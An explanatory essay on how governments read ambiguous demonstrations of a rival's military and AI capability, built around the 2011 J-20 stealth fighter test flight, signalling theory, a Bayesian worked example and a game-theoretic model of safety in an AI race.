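# How States Interpret Ambiguous Demonstrations of a Rival's AI Capability

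## What counts as a demonstration, and the three ways to read one

Governments learn about a rival's strength partly from capability demonstrations, which are events that let outsiders see what a state's technology can do, whether or not anyone meant them to. Examples include test flights, parades, software releases and accidents. Outsiders then have to work out whether the event was a message to them, a trial that would have gone ahead without them, or something the state didn't mean to reveal. This problem is much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but it now arises over language models, drone swarms and weapons that choose their own targets, above all between the United States and China. Much of the evidence on how observers interpret demonstrations comes from earlier weapons, and a Chinese fighter aircraft is a good starting point.

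### The J-20 over Chengdu

On 11 January 2011 a prototype of the J-20, China's first stealth fighter (an aircraft built to be hard to find on radar), flew from a factory airfield in Chengdu. AIN's *Chinese J-20 Stealth Fighter Takes Flight* (2011) reported that it took off at 12:50 pm with an older two-seat jet alongside and landed 18 minutes later. Senior officials had flown in from Beijing on two VIP airliners to watch. The Los Angeles Times' *Military tests China stealth fighter without telling leaders* (2011) reported that members of the public also watched, some climbing trees for a better view. Photographs of the aircraft had been circulating on Chinese websites since about Christmas.

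Robert Gates, the US Secretary of Defense, was in Beijing that day, hoping to improve relations between the two countries' armed forces. A few hours after the flight he met President Hu Jintao and asked about it. A senior US defence official said afterwards that neither Hu nor the other civilians in the room had known about it. Hu confirmed the flight and said it had been planned beforehand and had "absolutely nothing to do" with Gates's visit. Gates told reporters that the civilian leaders "seemed surprised by the test" and that he took Hu at his word. The next day, according to The New York Times' *Test Unrelated to Gates Visit, China Says* (2011), China's state news agency repeated the denial, and an essay on the Defence Ministry's website told Americans to "stop pointing fingers at the J-20" and consider their own air and naval deployments around China.

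Gates explained the flight in different ways. In Tokyo on 14 January he spoke of a "disconnect" between China's military and its civilian leaders, while insisting that Hu had ultimate authority (Los Angeles Times, *Gates confident of China leader's control over military*, 2011). He also attributed the flight to bureaucratic mistakes, and said American forces had more than once held an exercise without thinking of the foreign visitor then in Washington (International Business Times, *Stealth flight sparks China politics guessing game*). He was less forgiving in his 2014 memoir, where he described a "politically portentous stunt" that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had aimed at him (Kulacki, *Robert Gates on China*, 2014).

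### Signal, routine test or accident

A deliberate signal is a demonstration that a state stages so that a particular audience will draw a conclusion from it. The usual means are parades, press coverage and displays for foreign defence attachés, which *Reading the Tea Leaves*, an article on Chinese deterrence, treats as ways for a state to make its capabilities credible. Several details of the J-20's flight fit this description. Collins and Erickson (2011) pointed out in *China's New Project 718/J-20 Fighter* that Chinese test aircraft normally fly in plain primer, but this one had military paint and PLA insignia, and that the authorities could easily have kept the public from watching. Censors who usually delete talk of sensitive military matters left the posts up. Blaine Porter, a former State Department China analyst quoted by Defense Media Network, had no doubt that the timing was "a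 poke in the eye". Another possibility is that the message was for Washington but had little to do with Gates. Collins and Erickson cite a report by the defence publisher Jane's in which Chinese sources suggested that Beijing had brought the flight forward after the Pentagon agreed to modernise Taiwan's F-16 fighters.

A routine test is a trial or release that its owner holds for technical, commercial or training reasons and would have held without the foreign audience. The best evidence for reading the J-20 flight this way is the weather. AIN reported that the flight was originally due on 7 January, two days before Gates arrived, and that poor visibility forced a cancellation. Collins and Erickson write that cloud forced another on the 10th. Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told The New York Times that local factories run aircraft development in China and that engineers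 have more say than politicians over when a prototype flies. All this explains why the J-20 did not fly earlier, but not why nobody waited another day or two until Gates had gone. If the timing was deliberate, China may have chosen not to avoid his visit.

The routine reading would be much weaker if the J-20 had already flown in private. AIN reported suggestions that the first flight had happened earlier, somewhere more secret, because the aircraft looked so finished and the audience was so distinguished. *Indigenous Weapons Development in China's Military Modernization* (Chang and Dotson, 2012), a staff study for a commission that advises the US Congress, cites anonymous Chinese sources who said the aircraft had been flying for nearly a year. These claims are weak evidence, but they matter because an engineering milestone and a repeat performance for invited guests look the same on video.

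An accidental disclosure reveals a capability against its owner's wishes, through a leak, malfunction, incident or carelessness. The Christmas photographs may have been one. The flight took place in front of a reviewing stand, so it was hardly accidental, though it may have been unwelcome to Hu, who was due in Washington for a state visit eight days later. The classification depends heavily on who counts as the owner. If officers chose the date and kept it from Hu, the flight was a signal from the PLA but an accidental disclosure from his point of view.

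Chang and Dotson think it unlikely that Hu did not know about the test flight. Their strongest evidence is that Xi Jinping, then vice-president, was at the Chengdu test site on 10 January with another member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body. That report comes from Collins and Erickson, who took it from Chinese military websites and photographs. It calls for some caution because USC's *U.S. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates Visits China* lists Xi among the people Gates met on the same short trip, and Chengdu is more than 900 miles from Beijing. A simpler explanation, which does not depend on where Xi was, is that Hu would have known an expensive aircraft was close to flying but may well not have known the day. Abraham Denmark of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told The New York Times that Beijing had nothing like the American procedure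 in which civilian officials vet military activities for their effect on diplomacy.

In practice, the three categories overlap. The most common mix is probably a routine test that has to take place anyway, on a day someone picks with an audience in mind. Denmark thought China "must be aware" of the political signal in such tests, even if Hu had not known the timing. In *空军歼-20首飞试飞员李刚:曾遭遇发动机突然空中停车*, a later profile of the J-20's test pilot on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, a witness recalls that the pilot passed the reviewing stand at 1:11 p.m. on January 11, 2011. The profile calls this both a coincidence and a declaration.

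Some demonstrations are deliberate messages, but not to the rival. When pictures of a second Chinese stealth jet appeared in 2012, the defence analyst Carlo Kopp told Michigan Public (2012) that the timing suggested a display for the domestic audience. In a democracy, that audience would be voters. The intended audience may also be arms buyers, as when a manufacturer demonstrates a new drone at an air show. Foreign attachés who attend can easily assume the demonstration is meant for them.

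In a curated leak, officials allow or encourage an unofficial disclosure without announcing anything. The method appeals to states because they can show a capability without making an official statement. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, a new jet is hard to hide when everyone carries a camera, and the Chinese authorities use military enthusiasts with phones as part of their information operations. Collins and Erickson call the J-20 flight "a muted strategic communication" that avoided a formal provocation just before Hu's trip. The method has lasted. Kadidal (2024), in *Two Chinese stealth aircraft programmes emerge unexpectedly*, describes two more Chinese prototypes that surfaced through social media video on 26 December 2024.

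### Three separate questions

An observer of an ambiguous demonstration wants to know whether the capability is real, whether the rival's leadership intended outsiders to see it, and what the leadership plans to do with it. Evidence that settles one of these questions may not settle the others.

AVweb's *China's Stealth Fighter, Or Political Prop?* reported that some sources were not convinced the leaked pictures of the J-20 showed a working prototype. The aircraft's flight settled that question. It was what the political scientist Robert Jervis called an index, evidence that observers trust because they think the sender cannot fake it, but it showed only that the airframe could fly. The Pentagon's spokesman said that American officials were unsure how stealthy or capable the design was, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Clapper*. Collins and Erickson were still waiting for proof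 of an advanced radar and of sensors that pool their data, and they judged engines the main bottleneck.

Observers seem to judge whether a rival's leadership intended a display by what they already believe about who gives orders there. Robert Gates said that under Hu one could attribute an aggressive move to the PLA acting alone, whereas under Xi "you've got to assume President Xi approved that", as the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping has firmer grip on PLA than Hu Jintao did* reported. The older assumption was also convenient, because relations suffer less if American policymakers can blame a rogue general, as The Diplomat's *Robert Gates Worries About China's Growing Military* (2014) observed. The newer assumption can mislead, because a president who approves a programme does not necessarily choose the day of each test, and treating every event as approved ignores the possibility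 that some are routine. It also reinforces the tendency, which Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes as hard-wired in human beings, to assume intention where none exists.

A rival's purpose is the hardest thing to read from its hardware. In *The J-20 Fighter Aircraft and the State of China's Defense Science, Technology*, Cheung (2011) took the jet's online debut as a signal that China meant to become a world-class military power within a decade, and James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, said much the same. A government could not learn from either conclusion what China would fight over, or how hard. Admiral Mike Mullen, then the highest-ranking American officer, said the question about China's new weapons was "to try to understand exactly why", in an item that ran beside AFP's *Gates warns of civil-military disconnect in China* (2011).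 The Just Security article cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy could not answer his central question, how far the Soviet Union would go, by counting missiles.

All of this is harder with AI. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a model is a file that its owner can copy and run wherever there are enough suitable chips. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI "escapes easy counting" and that current assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate, so rival governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead. A system that scores well on a test may do much worse in the field, against jamming, bad data and an enemy who adapts. Civilian and military uses also overlap, so outsiders can infer little about a model's purpose from the model itself. For example, a model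 that helps programmers find flaws in their own software can help an intruder find flaws in someone else's. Private firms hold much of the technology and release it with customers and competitors in mind. Hu's apparent surprise at the J-20 worried Gates, but it would be normal for a president to learn of a company's new model on the day of its release.

### False alarms, misses and the harm they do

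Observers can raise a false alarm, by reading a threat into a harmless event, or miss a real threat. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. An intelligence service that reports every oddity will miss few threats but raise many false alarms, and waiting for proof has the opposite effect. Reducing both errors requires better evidence or better use of it.

A government can also make both errors about the same event, because it is answering several questions. Washington may have mistaken bad weather for a snub in January 2011, and it had fairly clearly underestimated how quickly the aircraft was being developed. In 2009 Gates defended his decision to stop production of the F-22 stealth fighter at 187 aircraft, less than half of what the US Air Force said it needed. He said that by 2020 the United States would have about 1,200 stealth combat aircraft and "the Chinese will have zero",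 a remark that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Didn't Get the Memo* later criticized. That November a Chinese general said on state television that a fighter of this class might soon make its first flight. Chang and Dotson found that foreign forecasts had put prototype testing in 2012.

Clapper nevertheless told Congress that the flight "was not a surprise". The two accounts are compatible because US intelligence had followed the programme since the 1990s but underestimated its pace. Gates said in January 2011 that he had meant only that a "vast disparity" in numbers would remain in 2020 or 2025, which is a much safer forecast than a forecast of zero.

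A miss usually does harm by making a government complacent, so that it cuts a programme, neglects a defence or ignores a warning the other side meant seriously. The forecast was part of the case for ending F-22 production, though it is debatable whether that was such a mistake, given how large the American lead still was.

Of the ways false alarms cause harm, arms racing is the slowest. Each side arms against what it believes the other is preparing, which alarms the other further. Analysts quoted in the International Business Times piece expected the J-20 to push Japan and South Korea closer to the United States, and noted that Washington's renewed activity in the region had already angered Beijing. The complaint about American deployments in the Defence Ministry's essay was part of the same process on the Chinese side. How much the flight itself contributed is unclear. Chang and Dotson write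 that news of the J-20 prompted the United States to reassess its forces in the western Pacific, but their source is a newspaper article from two days after the flight.

Governments react much faster in a crisis. When forces are already on alert, a government that mistakes a test for the start of an attack may respond within hours. The result would be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through actions that nobody meant to escalate it. Rendall and colleagues argue that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to use force. The J-20 flew in a calm week, during a friendly visit, which helps explain why a possible insult led only to some sharp remarks.

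The remaining route is preventive attack, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. The J-20 gave the United States little reason to do this, since American intelligence expected the aircraft to enter service only around 2018, and seven years was long enough to build a response. Rendall and colleagues worry that AI could remove that interval. If leaders believe that AI will soon improve itself very quickly, a single impressive demonstration might persuade them that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Some scholars doubt that any such advantage would last, and scholars also disagree about whether uncertainty over a rival's strength makes war more or less likely. But a government that feared being overtaken would act on its own estimate of the time left, which it might have based on a company's product launch.

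## Theory: what a demonstration can tell an observer

An observer learns very little from a rival's demonstration if a weaker or less determined rival could have staged the same one. Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) centers on this problem, and much of the later theory concerns when a weaker rival could not have staged the same demonstration.

### Signals and indices

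Jervis divided the evidence that states get from one another into signals and indices. *Robert Jervis*, Snyder's survey of his career, says he borrowed from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described everyday life as a stage performance, and from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on threats. A signal, such as a speech or a press release, is as easy for a liar to send as for an honest government. An index, such as the J-20's flight, is hard to fake because faking it would be too expensive or because it is too closely tied to what the sender is. The day of that flight, if anyone chose it, was a signal.

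The same distinction applies to AI demonstrations. A minister's statement that a thousand drones can attack without human pilots is a signal. A foreign radar track of a thousand drones closing the gaps left by drones that dropped out is an index of coordination, though it doesn't show what would happen under jamming. An edited video of the same swarm is closer to the minister's statement, because the producer picks the best take and need not mention how many people were steering.

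A language model that foreigners can use gives them unusual evidence of its owner's capability. They can set it problems that the owner has never seen, and the owner can hardly fake correct answers. But the owner can easily hide ability by keeping back the strongest version or training the public one to refuse. The model's performance is therefore an index of the rival's minimum capability but not its maximum.

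Observers can also pick a bad index. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War warships. Soviet designers crowded missiles, guns and antennae onto the upper decks, and the ships looked invincible. American designers put their missiles inside the hull, so their ships looked unimpressive, though they would probably have won a battle. The Soviet designers may not have meant to mislead anyone, but a government that learns which evidence its rivals trust has a reason to fake it. A state that knows its rivals count data centres from satellite photographs, for example, could put up empty buildings to inflate the count. Jervis examined this manipulation of indices too.

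### Four ways to make a signal costly

Observers have fewer indices to go on when judging a rival's intentions. Michael Spence offered a partial answer to this problem in 1973, when he showed that employers can learn something about an applicant from a degree that taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find the degree harder to get. Similarly, a state that means its threat can show this by doing something that a bluffer would find too burdensome.

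Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can signal their interests credibly. They tie their hands by making a public commitment that they know voters or other domestic audiences will punish them for breaking. They sink costs by spending money in advance, for instance to mobilise troops. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits Schelling with proposing the idea of tying hands in the 1950s, when the United States was looking for a way to make threats of war over distant interests believable.

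Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a sincere government loses nothing by tying its hands, because it never breaks the commitment, whereas sincere and insincere governments both bear sunk costs. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either method. Fearon also suggested that a half-hearted signal can backfire, because a determined government would have gone further.

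Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two methods differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Treating these two differences separately gives four mechanisms. The AI examples in the table come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| | The cost is the same whatever the sender does next | The cost depends on whether the sender follows through |
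|---|---|---|
| **The sender pays now** | Sunk costs: building large facilities for testing AI systems | Reducible costs: investing in AI models whose workings people can interpret |
| **The sender pays later** | Installment costs: continuing to verify AI systems, or to account for the chips in data centres | Tying hands: a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |

Quek illustrates installment costs with an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building it is a sunk cost, and guarding and staffing it for years afterwards are installment costs. An observer will probably discount the installment costs somewhat, because they lie in the future and the sender might stop paying.

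With reducible costs, the sender pays now and recovers some of the value only by carrying out its threat. Bomb shelters, for example, are a waste of money if peace holds but make war less terrible for the government that built them. Quek thinks this helps explain why states often send signals that cost little and would barely affect the fighting, which had puzzled Jervis. In Quek's survey experiments, reducible costs were the only kind that made a threat more believable even when the cost was low.

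During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, President Kennedy evacuated families from the American base at Guantanamo, and Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Nikita Khrushchev received that report and two other pieces of intelligence just before he wrote to Kennedy proposing a settlement. Quek counts the hospital order as a signal, but it may have looked more like an index to Khrushchev, since he learned of it from his own spies and not from an American announcement.

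Most real actions combine several mechanisms. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev argues that military moves both sink costs and tie hands, and that theorists who considered only the money spent were too quick to reject mobilisation as a way of communicating.

The scheme is harder to apply to a capability demonstration, which may contain no threat or promise. CSET's examples are mostly commitments to be careful, and none is a display of strength. A state that shows off a drone swarm has usually spent a great deal on it, but would have done so without a foreign audience. The expense is therefore evidence that the programme is serious, but not that the demonstration was meant for foreigners. The state gives up only some secrecy and perhaps some goodwill by showing the swarm.

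The loss of goodwill can be informative by itself. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* presents a bargaining model in which even threats that require no sacrifice to make carry information, because a threat may sour the whole relationship and a government that cares little about the issue will not want to risk that. By this reasoning, visitors can learn something from an unannounced test during a summit, provided that the people who approved it had thought about the talks.

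### Why senders show too much or too little

States usually exaggerate to get better terms in a dispute, since a government gains if its rival overestimates its strength or how much it cares about the outcome. Exaggeration is hard to catch in peacetime because, as Holmes puts it, following Luttwak, advanced weapons are "black boxes" until somebody uses them in battle. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* suggests a less obvious motive, describing Chinese and Russian disclosures as a possible way to make competitors spend money on defences against something they only partly understand. A state with this aim can benefit from releasing a frightening video even if the system it shows is mediocre.

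A strong state may also want to look weak. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) begins with the autumn of 1950, when American leaders had to decide whether to send their forces into North Korea. They judged that China was unlikely to intervene, partly because they saw none of the preparations a serious threat would have required, such as air raid precautions in Beijing or the mobilisation of manpower. In late November American commanders estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea. They marched over mountain roads, hid during the day, and stood still if an aircraft passed while they were in the open. Their counterattack shattered the American-led offensive that began on 24 November.

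China could have deterred the Americans by letting them see this army. The difficulty is that a threat may fail, and the other side is then better prepared for the war. In Slantchev's model one state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. If its rival refuses, there is a war, and the rival must decide whether to pay for extra arms first. The rival does not know whether it faces a strong opponent or a weak one, and extra arms are worth buying only against a strong one. Let *s* be the amount by which arming reduces a strong opponent's chance of winning, *w* the same for a weak opponent, and *k* the cost of arming as a share of what the two sides are fighting over. The rival arms if it thinks the probability that its opponent is strong is at least

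(*k* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*).

Suppose an observer can arm at a cost of 0.15, which would cut a strong opponent's chance of victory from 0.7 to 0.4 and a weak opponent's from 0.3 to 0.2. Arming is then worthwhile only if the observer puts the probability that its opponent is strong above (0.15 − 0.1) / (0.3 − 0.1), or 0.25. A strong state that keeps its rival's estimate below 0.25 goes to war with a 70 per cent chance of winning instead of 40 per cent. Slantchev shows that such a state will sometimes make the same modest demand as a weak state, accepting a worse deal if the rival agrees so that it can fight an unprepared rival if the demand is refused. Observers therefore cannot treat the absence of a costly signal as proof of weakness.

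The Korean case fits the model only if China would have preferred to keep the Americans out without fighting. Slantchev cites historians who think Beijing wanted the war, and if they are right, the secrecy is not puzzling. Either way, the reasoning applies wherever a threat would prompt a response that makes the threat harder to carry out. Slantchev adds that democracies may be at a disadvantage because open political debate makes it harder for their leaders to hide how determined they are. If so, Beijing may learn more from arguments in Congress than Washington can learn from Chinese state media, although American weapons programmes can be as secret as anyone's.

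This problem is sharper for secret weapons. The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long study what they call clandestine capabilities, which, unlike tanks, may stop working once a rival knows about them. For example, a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw is useless once the enemy has fixed the flaw. But a secret weapon cannot deter a rival that has never heard of it, and the rival is unlikely to believe a claim made without evidence.

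Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a state in a long peacetime competition is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it could replace it with something similar and if it doubts that the rival can respond with countermeasures. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, give an example of each choice. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme in the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, to interfere with Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could probably have repaired the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so Washington kept quiet. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released American recordings of Soviet air defence communications. The ability to intercept this traffic was useful but hardly unique, and Soviet Air Defence Forces were likely to resist an expensive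 overhaul.

A state can sometimes avoid choosing between disclosure and secrecy by revealing what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union learn that the technology was real but fed it false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to defeat it. Holmes thinks such partial disclosure is normal and adds that secrecy also harms military performance, because crews who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions will use it badly. Disclosure may also spread the technology, a risk that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) raised in *Correspondence*, an exchange over Green and Long's article.

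Observers therefore see a biased sample of a rival's capabilities. The capabilities a state shows on purpose are likely to be ones it can tolerate others copying or countering. For example, a state will usually hide a hacking tool that depends on a single flaw, while a model that keeps finding new flaws is safer to advertise. The bias may be smaller in a crisis. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, suggests that a state might then reveal a secret capability as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in a contest of nerves, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. An impressive unveiling might therefore come from a state that expects to do badly in battle.

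### Threats and reassurances

Yoder distinguishes between two kinds of signalling. In coercive bargaining, a state tries to convince its rival that it cares a great deal about a dispute and will fight over it, so a bluffer pretends to be more hostile than it is. In reassurance, a state tries to convince its rival that their goals are compatible, so a bluffer pretends to be friendlier than it is.

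A threat and a reassurance can look the same because one event may serve as both. A government might invite foreign officers to watch a drone swarm attack a target, then have a human operator call off a second attack halfway, perhaps to show that people remain in control of the weapon. The guests also learn that the swarm works and that the hosts can attack or stop as they please, which a government making a threat would want them to know. Schelling noted that threats themselves need reassurance, since "Stop or I'll shoot" only works if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot.

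Observers also often can't tell which dispute an action concerns. A swarm exercise on China's coast might be about Taiwan or foreign sales, and American swarm trials in the Pacific would leave Beijing with similar doubts. Yoder argues that this ambiguity hurts reassurance more than coercion. A state making a threat wants its rival to know which issue it cares about, so that it gets concessions on that issue. But a hostile state that wants to seem friendly will claim that its alarming actions concern something the observer cares little about.

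Reassurance is harder for two more reasons. First, the steps that would reassure a rival, such as cutting forces or giving up an efficient offensive weapon, usually leave even a peaceful state more exposed, so peaceful states are reluctant to take them. Hostile states can copy the weaker gestures that remain. Second, a state whose power is growing has a reason to behave well until it no longer needs to. Yoder uses this to explain why American observers in the early 2000s learned so little from China's cooperative behaviour. Growing power has the opposite effect on threats, because a rising state that is willing to fight now will be even more willing later. Yoder concludes that reassurance is systematically harder than threatening, though not impossible.

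In AI, it is often unclear which state is rising. Washington and Beijing could each believe that the other is catching up or pulling ahead, and each would then discount the other's reassurances and believe its threats.

### A worked example

An observer could use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to weigh the three readings of a demonstration. Suppose a rival's state television airs a video of a drone swarm during a summit without announcing it first. The observer needs a prior for each reading, which is how probable it seemed before considering the video's timing and form. The priors might be 0.2 for a deliberate signal, 0.6 for a routine test and 0.2 for an accidental disclosure.

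The observer also needs a likelihood for each reading, the probability of seeing this evidence if that reading is true. A broadcast during the summit would be a natural way to send a signal, so that likelihood is 0.5. Footage of a routine test might happen to air that week but usually would not, so its likelihood is 0.1. State television seldom broadcasts anything by accident, so the likelihood for an accident is 0.05. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same with better ones. The observer multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the products, here 0.17, to get the posterior, the probability of that reading after seeing the evidence.

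| Reading | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior if such videos air often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate signal | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Routine test | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Accidental disclosure | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The observer at first thought a routine test three times as likely as a signal, but now thinks a signal is the most likely explanation. The last column changes only how often state television airs such videos. If it airs them often, footage of a routine test is much more likely to appear in any given week, including the week of the summit. Raising that likelihood from 0.1 to 0.4 makes the total 0.35, and a routine test is again the most likely reading by a wide margin, although the video and the summit are the same. A signal and a routine test would be equally likely if that likelihood were one in six.

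Observers can estimate how often a rival would air such a video anyway by counting similar videos that aired when nothing diplomatic was going on. But a swarm video in a quiet week attracts little attention, so they may not think to count it, and they will then overestimate how unusual the one during the summit was. A company that releases a new model every few weeks will release some of them during summits by chance.

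Further evidence helps if it is more probable under one reading than another. Suppose the observer learns that the factory had booked the airspace before the two governments agreed on a date for the summit. Say that such an early booking has a probability of 0.5 if the test was routine or the disclosure accidental, but only 0.1 if the video was a signal. Starting from the first set of posteriors, the probability of a signal falls from 0.59 to 0.22, and that of a routine test rises to 0.67. Ten newspaper articles about the same video would not change these probabilities, because the articles would be equally likely under every reading.

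The observer's prior also matters. An observer who began with 0.5 for a signal, 0.4 for a routine test and 0.1 for an accident would put the probability of a signal at 0.85 if such videos were rare, and still at 0.60 if they aired all the time. Two careful analysts who agree on every likelihood can therefore disagree about what the same broadcast meant.

People are probably worse at this than the formula. Jervis proposed in a 1968 article, *Hypotheses on Misperception*, that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous. He thought these theories also help determine what people notice. A suspicious observer may then count the same suspicion twice, in the prior and again when judging how oddly timed the video was. Snyder adds that, in Jervis's account, people who see too much intent in a rival's actions also underestimate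 how much the rival is reacting to them.

A sender can take advantage of this. Heuer's *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* uses experimental psychology to conclude that deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already believes. A state could broadcast swarm exercises every week until foreign analysts stopped paying attention and then use one as cover for an attack.

The example also leaves out the mixed case, a routine test that somebody moved to a convenient day. An observer can add a fourth row for it, but will then need a prior for how often officials interfere with test schedules, and such interference is much harder to count than videos.

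### Two assumptions that often fail

Costly signalling works only if the observer knows roughly what an action cost the sender and what it would have cost a bluffer. Washington has to guess what Chinese leaders would lose by retreating from a position they had taken in state media, and Beijing has to guess how much voters would punish an American president for breaking a promise. Even historians with access to the records have trouble finding these costs. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that punishment by domestic audiences was crucial in any of them.

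The problem is worse for promises of restraint. Yoder argues that publics are often hawkish and unlikely to punish a leader for dropping a concession to an adversary. An American or Chinese pledge not to deploy some autonomous weapon may therefore constrain the leader very little, and a well-informed rival would know this. A signal can also harm its sender more than the sender expected. CSET gives the example of American promotion of "democratic AI", which may strain relations with partners who do not share those values and invite accusations of hypocrisy.

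The theory also assumes that the sender is a single actor. If officers of the PLA chose the day of the J-20's flight without telling Hu Jintao, Hu bore most of the risk to the talks with Gates, and the officers' willingness to take that risk was no evidence of his. Private companies are even more separate from their governments. CSET notes that they may think about costs differently from governments and may have interests at odds with those of the country where they are based. A company that releases a model stakes its own money and reputation, while its government may stake nothing.

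Secrecy can divide a government in the same way. Green and Long describe how the United States protects its most sensitive projects through special access programmes, which only a limited number of people may know about, so very few officials have a complete picture. An American diplomat who denies knowledge of a secret test may be telling the truth, as Hu may have been, so an official's apparent surprise is weak evidence in either country.

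The observing state is also made up of different actors. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, argues that personal biases and organisational habits affect which evidence people find credible, and predicts that political leaders and intelligence agencies in the same country will differ. Gates could see Hu's reaction in person, while an analyst in Washington had the photographs, the paint scheme and the weather in Chengdu.

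## Theory: whether knowing more about a rival's progress lowers the danger

A government that interprets a demonstration correctly knows more about its rival. According to many theories of war, this makes fighting less likely, because two states that agree about who would win have less reason to fight. But in a race to build a dangerous new technology, accurate knowledge can also do harm. Rivals who learn that they are nearly level both have a reason to hurry, which usually means taking less care over safety.

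### A model of a dangerous race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, worked out when knowledge helps and when it hurts. In their model, two states race to build something powerful that might cause a disaster for both, such as a biological weapon or an advanced AI system. Each state starts with a capability *x*, which stands for its wealth, scientists and other resources, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. The probability that state *i* beats state *j* is

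e^(*m*·*k*ᵢ) / (e^(*m*·*k*ᵢ) + e^(*m*·*k*ⱼ)).

The number *m* measures the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.2 in performance wins with a probability of about 0.55 if *m* is 1, 0.73 if *m* is 5 and 0.98 if *m* is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low in a new field, where luck matters and nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology improves on an existing one.

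The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and causes the disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A working technology is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η (eta) measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to both. Each state therefore wants to win, but may prefer losing to a careful rival over winning recklessly.

Knowledge has the clearest effect in the extreme case where *m* is so large that the better performer always wins. Let η be 0.9, so that losing is almost as bad as a disaster. If both states know both capabilities, the weaker one will cut its safety to a tenth of the stronger one's but no further, because below that point it would rather lose. The stronger state has to outperform a rival that is willing to cut that far, so it can only afford safety equal to its lead in capability divided by 0.9. A lead of 0.2 pays for safety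 of 0.22, which leaves a 78 per cent chance of disaster. If each state knows only its own capability, it cannot adjust to the gap, and it chooses safety equal to its own capability divided by 1.9. The paper's formulas give these results for three pairs of rivals:

| Capabilities of the two states | Chance of disaster if both capabilities are public | Chance of disaster if each state knows only its own |
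|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 100% | 63% |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 78% | 58% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 0% | 37% |

Public knowledge raises the danger for the close pairs and lowers it for the unequal pair, in which the leader can see that it has time to be careful. This pattern matters more than the 100 per cent figure, which should not be taken literally.

Which effect is larger on average depends on *m*, which sets how strongly performance affects the chance of winning. With η at 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer when *m* is below about 6 and riskier above that. At *m* = 6, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time. When extra performance raises the chance of winning only slightly, rivals who know they are level have little to gain by cutting corners, and both become much more careful.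 States that can't see each other's capabilities adjust more slowly.

An informative demonstration moves a race from private knowledge towards public knowledge. On this account, it should lower the danger early on, while success in research still depends heavily on chance, or when rivals are far apart in capability, but raise it late in a race between close rivals. In the model, the race is also at least as safe when neither state knows even its own capability as when each knows its own. A routine test could therefore add to the danger by informing the state that ran it, even if no other state observed it.

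### How far to trust the model

The 0 per cent in the table holds only if the loser never uses its own version of the technology. The weaker state in that row still chose a safety level of only 0.1. If its experiments could also cause a disaster, which seems likely with AI, a visible gap would be much less reassuring. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the model to cover this case and found that the risk rises as the loser's choices matter more.

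The disaster in the model is also an accident, so the model leaves out war. A demonstration could make accidents more likely and war less likely, or the reverse, and much of the recent dispute is between people worried about different dangers.

The states also choose their safety levels only once. In a longer contest, a state that sees its rival speed up can respond, and that prospect may keep both of them slow. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled this kind of contest between two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and found that restraint is harder to sustain if each firm's internal capabilities stay hidden for a time before release, presumably because a firm can then race ahead before the other notices. Governments watching each other's laboratories face the same delay.

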